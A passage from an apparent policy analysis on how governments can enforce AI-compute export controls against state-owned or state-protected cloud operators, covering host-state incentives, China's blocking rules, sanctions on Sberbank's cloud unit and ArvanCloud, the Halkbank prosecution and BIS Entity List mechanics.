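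State-owned factories paid 6 to 7 percentage points less of their charges than private ones. Collectively owned factories, many of which belonged to townships and villages, paid 8 to 12 points less. So bargaining power did not simply rise with the state's stake, and a close tie to local officials may have helped more than a formal link to Beijing. The advantage was also limited, since the average factory paid about 96 percent of its charges. The main estimates rest on fewer than 400 observations from one city.

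Factories with a record of accidents, conflicts with neighbors or complaints from residents paid 5 to 7 points more than others. A prohibited training run gives people living near the data center no reason to complain, because it doesn't pollute a local river and any harm falls abroad.

*Polluting thy neighbor* (2016) found that Chinese provinces collected pollution fees most leniently in their most downstream counties, where dirty water soon flowed into the next province, and that polluting activity rose there. Counties in the interior of a province showed no such pattern. A host state, whatever its stake in the operator, is in much the same position as those provinces when a breach troubles only Washington.

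These studies support the idea that shared interests weaken enforcement, but their percentages can't be applied to compute. The effects were modest, and most of the violations were ones no government had ordered, such as missed tests and excess emissions, under the country's own laws. A state cloud that runs a prohibited job for its own defense ministry has a much stronger protector than a municipal waterworks does, but one that rents a few hundred chips to a barred start-up for extra revenue may not be much better protected.

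### Divided governments

Ministries within a host government compete for money and influence, so the government does not have the single set of interests assumed in the argument. A trade ministry negotiating lower tariffs may want the operator punished, while the digital ministry that launched the operator objects. The outcome then depends on which ministry the head of government backs.

China has restricted its own technology companies' access to Nvidia chips. By August 2026 the United States had licensed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, reportedly up to 100,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing admitted only a limited number, using case-by-case import licenses, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside mainland China. Both companies wanted the chips, but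 the government gave priority to securing customers for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese customs officers could serve the same goal by seizing smuggled Nvidia chips, which would incidentally enforce an American rule that Beijing rejects.

A central government can also push reluctant officials to enforce rules. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes research by Shaoda Wang, Guojun He and colleagues on Chinese water-monitoring stations. After Beijing announced new pollution targets in 2003, officials cracked down on factories just upstream of a station, whose waste would show up in its readings. Those factories emitted 57 percent less than the ones just downstream, but the crackdown lowered their productivity by 24 percent. It reached only the few kilometers where pollution would affect the readings. In a data center, officials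 would likewise be more likely to enforce rules about the number of chips in the building, which is easier to measure, than rules about what the chips compute.

### Owners who can dismiss managers

State ownership can also make violations faster to correct. A prosecutor who wants to stop a private operator must gather evidence, go to court and perhaps wait through appeals. A government that owns the operator can call the chief executive and have a customer disconnected that afternoon, or replace the chief executive.

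The case of China Telecom's chairman, Chang Xiaobing, shows the difference in speed. The Communist Party's discipline agency announced an investigation of him in late December 2015, and he resigned within days. A court did not sentence him for bribery until May 2017.

But Chang's offense was corruption, which harms the owner. The power to dismiss managers helps with a compute breach only if the owner wants the breach to end, and no government is publicly known to have removed a cloud operator's managers for breaking a compute rule. Dismissal may also conceal the facts, because a government that quietly replaces an executive does not have to publish evidence. A supplier state may then never learn how many chips the customer used or whether the customer moved to another site. Some treaties address the conflict of interest by requiring states to separate the regulator from the owner.

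### Hosts that want more chips

A host's interest in buying more American chips can outweigh its stake in the operator. In the invented example, doubling the value of the next chip order to $1 billion halves the break-even probability to 4 percent. This may be why Thailand's Board of Investment threatened to revoke companies' incentives after reports about OBON, rather than defend them. Threatening unnamed companies is easy, though, and an order against an operator that the government itself had promoted would be a better test.

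The same reasoning predicts little help from a country that expects few chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but has now stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). While those sales lasted, Washington could threaten to end them if Beijing refused to help with an investigation, but that threat no longer works now that shipments have stopped. A supplier state that already withholds all its chips has to offer an incentive or find another penalty.

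### Hosts that reject the rule

China says it has no duty to enforce the rule, because the United States has no right to regulate dealings between China and other countries. After BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for foreign laws that reach beyond their own borders. He accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between China and third countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry added that the rule broke with a consensus between the two presidents and disrupted semiconductor supply chains.

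Chinese law now gives these objections practical force. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two regulations to its 2021 rules on forbidding compliance with foreign laws. One concerns supply chain security, and the other, Decree No. 835, concerns foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the decree covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the lawful rights of its citizens and organizations. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* notes that this scope goes beyond traditional sanctions and export controls.

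Under the decree, the government can formally identify a foreign measure as unlawful and prohibit companies from obeying it. It can also take countermeasures and put foreign organizations on a "Malicious Entity List", and injured parties can sue for damages, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese legal website. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the commerce ministry has since issued its first blocking order against American sanctions.

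Suppose a data center company has sites in Malaysia and Shanghai, and BIS tells it to stop renting chips in Malaysia to a Beijing firm or lose future chip shipments. If China's commerce ministry prohibits compliance, cutting off the customer could expose the Shanghai business to penalties and a lawsuit. *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (Debevoise, 2026) warns multinationals about conflicts of this kind. A state-owned operator inside China has a simpler choice, because its owner and its regulator both tell it to ignore BIS.

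Other governments besides China's have ordered companies to disregard American export controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France, both American allies, thought the United States had exceeded its authority. Britain barred several companies from complying, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American manufacturer to ship its compressors. The administration dropped the controls that November.

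China also claims extraterritorial jurisdiction of its own. According to the CTILS commentary, Decree No. 835 expressly affirms that jurisdiction for the first time. China's rare earth limits of October 2025 covered foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the limits the next month. The two countries disagree about which extraterritorial laws are legitimate, and no court has the authority to settle the question for both.

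China's open refusal calls for a different remedy than neglect does. Pressure, training or better evidence may get a negligent regulator to act, but a government that denies the rule's authority would first have to agree to a rule of its own.

### The same test for the United States

The United States wrote the export rules and has its own reasons to enforce them, but its president openly protects Nvidia. Nvidia designs chips and is mainly a supplier to cloud operators. The federal government holds no controlling stake in it, but it is a national champion by the protection test. The events of November 2026 are an example of that protection during an investigation.

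Jensen Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is a spy.

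On November 17 Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. President Trump then campaigned for Huang's return, and on November 23 he reportedly joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for it. Hours later Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. The board said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). A White House spokesman explained that "we have to protect our geniuses".

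Trump called Huang a "great patriot and national treasure" (Lee, 2026, *Trump Applauds NVIDIA’s Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang*). Asked whether Nvidia's falling share price had influenced him, he answered "probably so", but said that the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). The shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of the announcement. If China's president had telephoned Alibaba's board to save its chief executive during a smuggling investigation, it would be strong evidence that Beijing protects Alibaba, and Trump's call is equally strong evidence that Washington protects Nvidia. The case also reverses the usual point about dismissing managers, because a private board quickly removed Huang and the government worked to reinstate him.

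The Trump administration and Nvidia also had financial ties. Huang and Trump brokered an arrangement that routed Nvidia's H200 sales to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If the tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of the latest quarter's sales, the government received about $600 million. Huang also told senators that he had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The H200 sales were lawful, and no public evidence connects the donation to any enforcement decision.

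This does not show that the government has shielded Nvidia from punishment. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang conceded for the first time that smugglers had moved computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that the company had obeyed export law and had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted its attempts to check some chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The official may be right, but the White House had already vouched for Huang while the investigation was open, so a prosecutor who later found wrongdoing would have to contradict the president.

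Other parts of the government pushed the opposite way. BIS issued its remote-access rule, which threatens Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia, on the same day Trump told reporters he "would not mind" Huang's return. Senators of both parties attacked Huang at the hearing, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

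The decision rule works differently for Washington than for a host state abroad, because no other country is likely to punish the United States for failing to enforce its own export controls. The pressure to enforce them is domestic. American officials believe that smuggled chips strengthen China's military, and Congress can punish an administration that ignores this. Much of this motive would be missing under a treaty limiting what American data centers may do, because much of the harm from a breach would fall on other countries. Washington would have to decide whether to shut down servers at Amazon or Microsoft because a foreign government had complained.

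## Financial sanctions and prosecution

When a host state does not act against its own operator, another government can try to punish the operator from abroad by cutting it off from foreign money or by charging it and its managers with crimes. Neither step needs the host's permission, but both work only on what the operator owns, buys or sells outside its home country.

### How sanctions reach a company

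The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American financial sanctions. Its strongest measure against a single company is to "block" it, which means that anyone in the United States who holds the company's money or property must freeze it. The company still owns the frozen assets but cannot move or use them. Americans also may not buy from the company, sell to it or lend to it without a license. The block automatically covers any firm in which blocked owners together hold at least 50 percent. If OFAC blocked China Telecom's parent, the block would cover China Telecom too.

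These bans can also stop a deal between two foreign companies. When a Gulf company pays a Taiwanese server maker in dollars, the money usually passes through an American bank, and that bank must freeze the payment if either company is blocked.

If the two companies pay each other in yuan through Chinese banks, no American is involved. Secondary sanctions are meant for that case. The United States threatens to punish the foreign bank or supplier, for instance by closing its dollar accounts. A bank that does a lot of business in dollars will usually drop the blocked customer, but a small bank that does none can take the risk.

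Export restrictions differ from financial sanctions because they apply to the goods, wherever they go. A cloud company barred from receiving advanced American chips can keep its dollar accounts and sell its services in New York. A blocked company loses both, but a Chinese firm can lawfully sell it Chinese servers for yuan, subject to the risk of secondary sanctions. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian imports of goods under Western export bans fell by 55 percent after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Freezing a company's bank account does not directly affect which goods cross the border.

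The damage from a block depends on how much of the company's business is abroad. Suppose a state-owned cloud company earns $1 billion a year, $50 million of it from foreign customers. If sanctions drive them all away, the government can make up the loss by having domestic customers, mostly its own ministries, pay about 5 percent more. A company that earned $600 million of its $1 billion abroad would have to charge its remaining customers two and a half times as much. Imports are harder to replace than lost revenue, because a government can give its company any amount of local currency but cannot print the dollars or yuan that foreign suppliers want.

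Other governments face the same limit when they punish American companies. Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary in 2022, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. Russian courts later imposed fines larger than the world's GDP, but Google's money was outside Russia.

### What happened to sanctioned Russian firms

The best evidence on how such sanctions affect companies comes from Russia after its annexation of Crimea in 2014. In *The Sword and the Shield*, a 2017 working paper published in the *European Economic Review* in 2020, Ahn and Ludema identified 584 companies that the United States or the European Union had sanctioned, directly or through an owner or manager, by December 2016. They found 545 of them in a database of company accounts and added 2,392 subsidiaries. They then compared changes in these firms between 2012 and 2016 with changes in about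 78,000 other firms in the same countries and industries, to avoid mistaking the effects of the fall in the oil price for those of sanctions.

Relative to those peers, sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their revenue, half the value of their assets and a third of their staff. But the state appeared to protect some of them. Ahn and Ludema combined three official Russian lists of companies important to defense, the economy or the banking system into a list of 374 "strategic" firms, 40 of which were under sanctions. Their estimates imply the following changes:

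| | Other sanctioned firms | Strategic sanctioned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −27% | −1% |
| Assets | −51% | −32% |
| Employees | −35% | −20% |

Ahn and Ludema explain this with a model in which the government buys from each firm and can nationalize it at some cost. If the government values the firm's output highly enough, the threat of nationalization is credible, and the government can take the firm's profits in good years while covering its losses in bad ones. Sanctions still raise the firm's costs, but the government pays the added costs. Bank Rossiya, for example, received a contract to service Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market about a month after the United States sanctioned it.

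Ahn and Ludema found no detectable effect of state ownership once they accounted for strategic status. That would be consistent with a government protecting companies it needs, whether or not it owns them, but the estimate for revenue is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Firms that were themselves blocked did not lose revenue compared with their peers, a less noticed result that complicates the case for blocking a cloud company. The losses fell on firms linked to a blocked individual and on those under "sectoral" sanctions, which restrict only certain dealings, such as long-term loans. Ahn and Ludema suggest that foreign banks and suppliers may have avoided whole industries in which blocked firms were common, which would have hurt their peers too.

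Nigmatulina (2023) offers another explanation in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*. She argues that Ahn and Ludema combined firms in Russia with foreign firms that were owned by sanctioned Russians and had assets Western governments could freeze. Using data on 600,000 firms inside Russia from 2012 to 2020, she found that sanctioned firms had 38 percent more capital than they would have had if they had followed the same trend as unsanctioned firms. After the sanctions, these firms received more government contracts and credit, and the state-owned ones also received more subsidies. If she is right, the average sanctioned firm inside Russia benefited from the sanctions.

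Both studies found that the state's help reduced the damage, but they disagree about whether it fully made up for it. Ahn and Ludema estimated that protecting strategic firms' revenue cost at least $13 billion. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn 2022), a slide presentation of later results, raised the estimate to $77 billion, so the cost is very uncertain. Nigmatulina calculated that moving resources to firms that already had too much capital also lowered Russia's productivity by 0.33 percent.

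A government that covers its cloud company's losses has less to spend on other things, and over several years that might persuade it to change course. But the prohibited computing can continue in the meantime. Cloud companies may also be more exposed than the average Russian firm because, according to Ahn, the harm was greatest in industries that relied on Western services, such as finance and technology.

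### Sberbank and Cloud.ru

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is majority-owned by the state. Its cloud business, SberCloud, was one of the few Russian operators with large AI machines. In 2021 Sberbank launched Christofari Neo, a supercomputer with more than 700 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

The United States restricted Sberbank's access to long-term loans from 2014, then blocked the bank completely in April 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Interfax's *U.S. extends sanctions to Sberbank Group cos, incl. subsidiaries in Ukraine, Kazakhstan* lists insurance, leasing and payment companies that OFAC named at the same time. While Sberbank owned SberCloud, OFAC's 50 percent rule blocked it without a separate listing.

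In May 2022 Sberbank sold its cloud business, SberCloud, along with streaming and biometrics companies, to a Moscow company called New Opportunities. The buyer was less than two months old and had starting capital of 10,000 rubles, then about $100, according to FDD's *Top Russian Bank Launches Apparent Attempt to Evade Sanctions* (2022), a Washington think tank brief. Sberbank said it had received a fair market price but did not disclose it. A statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sber Sells Off Digital Services to Evade Sanctions* (2022) described the buyer as unaffiliated with the bank and not under American or European sanctions. SberCloud then changed its name to Cloud.ru.

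If the sale was real, it took Cloud.ru outside the automatic American block. OFAC's rule depends only on ownership, so a bank could sell its shares and keep its influence over the company. To restore the block, OFAC would have to show that Sberbank still had an ownership interest or list the company by name. Britain sanctioned the buyer. Lursoft's *JSC New Opportunities* reproduces Britain's stated reasons, which mention the purchase from Sberbank and the strategic importance of Russia's digital sector. A British freeze also covers companies that the sanctioned firm owns or controls.

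Cloud.ru has grown quickly since then. Its revenue rose 50 percent in 2025 to 76.5 billion rubles (roughly $900 million), and more than half came from AI services and infrastructure, according to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026). It leases 56.1 megawatts of data-center capacity and plans to spend about 30 billion rubles building its own site, which may be larger. In April 2026, it was testing Russian and Chinese servers for the site. Export controls on American chips probably influenced the choice of suppliers more than OFAC's actions against Cloud.ru's former parent did.

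Sanctions may even have brought customers to Cloud.ru, the largest domestic provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped accepting new cloud customers in Russia in March 2022. In June 2024 the United States banned the supply of some business software, IT support and related cloud services to anyone in Russia. OFAC guidance (2024) allowed American firms to serve a Russian company's foreign subsidiary if the service did not reach the parent. Russian companies looking for computing power at home had fewer providers to choose from.

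Sberbank could still buy from Chinese firms. FX Empire's *Russia's Sberbank building domestic cloud solutions as sanctions hamper smart devices* reports that Sberbank's device unit used the cloud platform of Tuya, a Chinese company, while building a replacement. The threat of secondary sanctions made such purchases harder. In early 2024 several large Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, and that June the U.S. Treasury warned foreign banks that any significant transaction with Sberbank could expose them to sanctions.

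The United States has also sanctioned Russian data-center companies directly, including a unit of the state-controlled telecom company Rostelecom. Those companies had about 29 percent of Russia's cloud sales and 46 percent of its rented server racks, according to a consultant's estimate in Ukrainian News' *US relieves half of russia's data centers of technology and dollars*. As with Christofari Neo's chips, a freeze could make spare parts and new equipment harder to pay for, but the servers stayed in place and the US government could not switch them off.

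### ArvanCloud

Iran's ArvanCloud had far less to lose abroad. It is a private company, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Company Aiding in Internet Censorship* (2023) calls it a key partner of Iran's communications ministry in building a national network that the government uses to cut Iranians off from the global internet. The Treasury also alleged that the company has close ties to Iranian intelligence. The European Union had sanctioned it in November 2022, according to Iran International's *US Sanctions Company Over Iran’s Internet Censorship*. Both imposed sanctions over censorship, not over a breach of compute rules.

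In June 2023 OFAC blocked ArvanCloud, two of its senior figures and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. It also issued a license giving customers a limited period to end their contracts (*Iran-related Designations; Issuance of Iran-related General License*, 2023).

The block changed little about what ArvanCloud could buy from the United States, because an American embargo had barred most trade with Iran since 1995. Its main targets were the Emirati affiliate and foreign companies that might deal with ArvanCloud, since OFAC attached a warning about secondary sanctions to the listings. ArvanCloud could still serve Iranian ministries and businesses for rials, and buy from any foreign seller willing to take the risk. A state-backed operator in a country already under an embargo therefore has little reason to fear another listing, while Humain and G42 have much more because they have American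 chips and partners.

### Immunity for companies that a state owns

Criminal charges go further than an asset freeze, because a conviction can bring a fine, forfeiture of property and prison for individuals. A state-owned company may claim sovereign immunity, the defense that one country's courts should not judge another country. This immunity was once nearly absolute, but during the 20th century most courts narrowed it to acts that only a government can perform, such as making laws or commanding an army, and let people sue a state over its business dealings.

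The United States adopted a narrower version of state immunity in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The act treats a company as part of a foreign state if the state directly owns most of its shares, and generally protects it from lawsuits except over commercial activity connected with the United States. Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, regardless of its purpose. Any private company can rent out server time, so doing so would normally be commercial even if the state hoped to gain a strategic advantage. A defense ministry training a targeting model on its own servers would have a much better claim to immunity.

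The requirement of direct ownership excludes many operators. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that a subsidiary of a state-owned company does not qualify. China Telecom is such a subsidiary, so it would probably have no immunity under the act.

State-owned American companies can expect similar treatment abroad. China long favored absolute immunity for foreign states, but a law in force since January 2024 lets its courts hear cases against them over commercial activity. Amazon and Microsoft cannot claim state immunity anywhere because no state owns them.

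For decades, it was unclear whether the 1976 act applied to criminal cases. The courts settled the question in the prosecution of Halkbank, a Turkish state-controlled bank.

### The Halkbank case

American sanctions on Iran let Turkey keep buying Iranian oil and gas if the payments stayed in accounts in Turkey and Iran spent the money only on permitted trade, such as food. Halkbank held those accounts. American prosecutors alleged that it secretly moved $20 billion of the restricted money, turning oil revenue into gold and cash and documenting food shipments that never happened, according to Middle East Eye. The bank denied the charges.

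Turkey could have prosecuted the case itself. In December 2013 Turkish police arrested Halkbank's general manager and Reza Zarrab, the gold trader at the center of the alleged scheme, in a corruption investigation that also implicated the sons of cabinet ministers. Recep Tayyip Erdogan, then prime minister, called the investigation an attempted coup. His government reassigned the police and prosecutors, and new prosecutors dropped the case in 2014.

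American prosecutors charged Halkbank in October 2019. The bank had no branch in the United States and at first refused to answer the summons, so prosecutors asked the judge to impose a daily fine that would start at $1 million and rise until it appeared. It pleaded not guilty in March 2020 and then argued that it was immune from prosecution.

In April 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1976 act covers only civil cases and so gives no protection from prosecution. Two justices thought the act did apply to criminal cases but did not protect Halkbank, because its conduct fell under the act's commercial exception. The court sent the question of whether older, judge-made law protected the bank back to a federal appeals court, which held that it did not. In October 2025 the Supreme Court let that decision stand, as Reuters (2026) reported, so prosecutors could take the bank to trial after six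 years.

They never did. Erdogan, by then president, lobbied Donald Trump about the case during both of Trump's terms, according to bne IntelliNews' *US moves to end long-running sanctions evasion case versus Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026). The two met at the White House in September 2025, and Middle East Eye's sources say Trump promised then to settle the matter amicably.

In March 2026 the Justice Department and Halkbank signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges and later drop them if the company meets certain conditions. The bank had to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and hire a monitor to review its compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026). Christensen (2026) reported that it paid no penalty and admitted no guilt.

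Judge Richard Berman questioned the deal's terms at a hearing two days after it became public, citing objections from victims of terrorism (Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group*). But American judges have little power to reject such agreements. On June 10 prosecutors asked him to dismiss the charges permanently on foreign policy and national security grounds, according to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026). He dismissed them on June 17.

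The government was open about the exchange. At a hearing, prosecutor Michael Lockard said that the agreement arose from efforts to secure a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, in which Turkey had played "an instrumental role" (Middle East Online's *Halkbank cleared as US judge dismisses landmark Iran sanctions case*). That help may well have been worth more to the United States than a fine, but a private bank could not have offered it. Halkbank lost its legal argument for immunity and still avoided trial because its state owner could provide something the American president wanted.

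After the prosecution was dismissed, the bank's chief executive said he expected better access to foreign funding, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026). This suggests that the open case had deterred lenders.

The backing of a powerful government does not always protect a large company from punishment. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba and paid nearly $9 billion. President François Hollande had raised the case with Barack Obama, who said that he did not tell prosecutors what to do. BNP Paribas needed its dollar business more than Halkbank did, and it faced a president who declined to bargain. Those two differences probably matter more than BNP Paribas being private and Halkbank being state-owned.

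### Executives, brokers and suppliers

Prosecutors who cannot reach the company can still prosecute the people who work for it or sell to it, as they did in the Halkbank case. Police arrested Zarrab on a family trip to Florida in 2016, and he pleaded guilty and testified. The next year, police in New York arrested Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of the bank. A jury convicted him in January 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

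Later events weaken the case for relying on such prosecutions. Atilla returned to Turkey in July 2019, and that October, within a week of the bank's indictment, the government put him in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange. Prosecutors had also charged a former economy minister, who stayed out of their reach. An executive who expects a reward at home and can avoid countries where arrest is possible may accept the risk, but one with children at an American university or a house in London may not.

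Arresting a national champion's executive can also provoke its government. Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians within days and held them for almost three years, until Meng went home under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Some executives also have personal immunity. A serving head of government cannot be tried in another country's courts, and Humain's chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister. In 2022 the Biden administration told an American court that his office protected him from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and the judge dismissed the claims against him. Nobody has accused him of breaking a compute rule, but foreign prosecutors could not charge him with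 doing so while he was prime minister.

Brokers and suppliers have less protection. They often live or do business in the supplier state, and few governments will strain an alliance to protect one. In the Super Micro case, a broker has already pleaded guilty. In July 2025 Cadence, a California company that makes chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers and was itself beyond the reach of American courts.

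Prosecuting a supplier gives other suppliers a strong reason to check their customers, and it works even when the host state refuses to help. But prosecutions take years and require proof of what the supplier knew, and a foreign supplier with no American business may ignore the charges.

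## Entity listings

BIS can put a company on its Entity List with much less evidence than prosecutors need in court, and a listing warns every exporter at once. The list began in 1997 as a measure against nuclear proliferation. It now includes Chinese state laboratories, supercomputing centers and server makers, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how state-backed operators cope with being listed.

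### What a listing does

BIS can list a foreign party if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Sellers then need a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers in which the listed party takes part, according to the agency's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Each entry specifies which goods need a license and how BIS will treat applications. BIS listed Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling, in November 2026. The entry covers every item under US export regulations, with a presumption that BIS will refuse applications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

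An entity listing requires sellers to get a license before they export to the listed company. It is milder than the outright export ban that nearly closed the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018, because BIS can still grant licenses. The listed company also breaks no American law by running the chips it already has. If a state cloud company has 10,000 H100s when BIS lists it, and 5 percent of them fail each year without being replaced, it will still have about 8,600 after three years, though its rivals will have bought faster chips.

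A listing affects access to the best AI chips less for operators in China than for those in countries where American chips are easy to get. Sellers already need a license to supply these chips to Chinese companies, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A listing mainly makes that license harder to get. BIS considers H200 sales to unlisted Chinese companies case by case but normally refuses sales to listed ones.

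A listing also covers only goods under US jurisdiction, which include foreign-made goods only in some circumstances. BIS listed Huawei, a Chinese telecom company with a large cloud business, in May 2019. Huawei's revenue still grew by 19 percent that year and 4 percent the next, partly because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could keep making its chips. In 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, although some of that fall came from the sale of its Honor phone brand.

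Megaspeed's entry left out the footnote that BIS often uses to cover foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could block AI chip sales, since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its advanced computing rules already cover chips made abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

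### Adding and removing names

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the Defense, State and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a party by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), in which BIS announced 80 additions.

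If each of four departments independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a proposal, at least three will support it about 82 percent of the time, but all four will do so only 41 percent of the time. In practice the departments are not independent, since they all answer to the president, who can settle a dispute. But a negotiator who wants to offer removal from the list in exchange for better behavior still has to persuade every department, and a company that doubts the offer has less reason to change.

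Companies do come off the list when they give the departments what they want. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 for helping Egypt's government monitor and censor the internet. Sandvine agreed to leave dozens of countries, and BIS removed it that October. The Chinese unit of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, came off the list within weeks in 2025. Caixin (2025) reported that BIS allowed it to resume normal business ten days after Arrow took corrective action. Both were private companies that could decide to give up the offending business, while a state cloud company that trains models for its own army would need its government's agreement to do so.

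Adding a company can also be slow, despite the lower voting threshold. The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and around that time American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed its chief executive, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS did not list Megaspeed until 17 months later, after the scandal at Nvidia had made the case famous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that many other departments had wanted the listing but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

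Megaspeed has no publicly known state owner and denies wrongdoing. When BIS listed the company, it cited a risk of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. If concern about Beijing's reaction could delay action against a private company in Singapore, it could delay action against a Chinese national champion for longer.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS noticed and listed that one too. BIS said it had spent a great deal of effort chasing such companies.

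The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 automatically extended every listing to any foreign company in which listed parties owned at least 50 percent, the same threshold that OFAC uses for financial sanctions. The rule added stakes together, so a Malaysian data center would be covered if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. It also applied down a chain of ownership. If listed company A owned 60 percent of B, and B owned 60 percent of C, the rule would cover C even though A's share of C's profits was only 36 percent. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and were liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith. A smaller stake did not trigger the restrictions, but exporters had to investigate it as a warning sign.

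The rule extends from a listed company to the firms it owns, but not to its parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. A government whose cloud company is listed can therefore set up a second one under the same ministry and have it order the chips. BIS would then have to list the new company by name.

The United States suspended the rule for one year in November 2025 under a trade truce with China. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the extension to the truce. As of December 2026, a parent's listing again does not apply to its separate subsidiaries unless BIS has named them. The rule will return automatically in January unless BIS acts again.

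China has a similar list and bargains with it in the same way. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 16 American entities. It has since suspended those bans, and in November 2026 extended the suspension for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Governments can trade the suspension of a whole rule more easily than the removal of a single company, because the committee does not have to clear companies one by one. But a state-owned operator that expects the next summit to bring relief has less reason to change its conduct.

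### Inspur and Aivres

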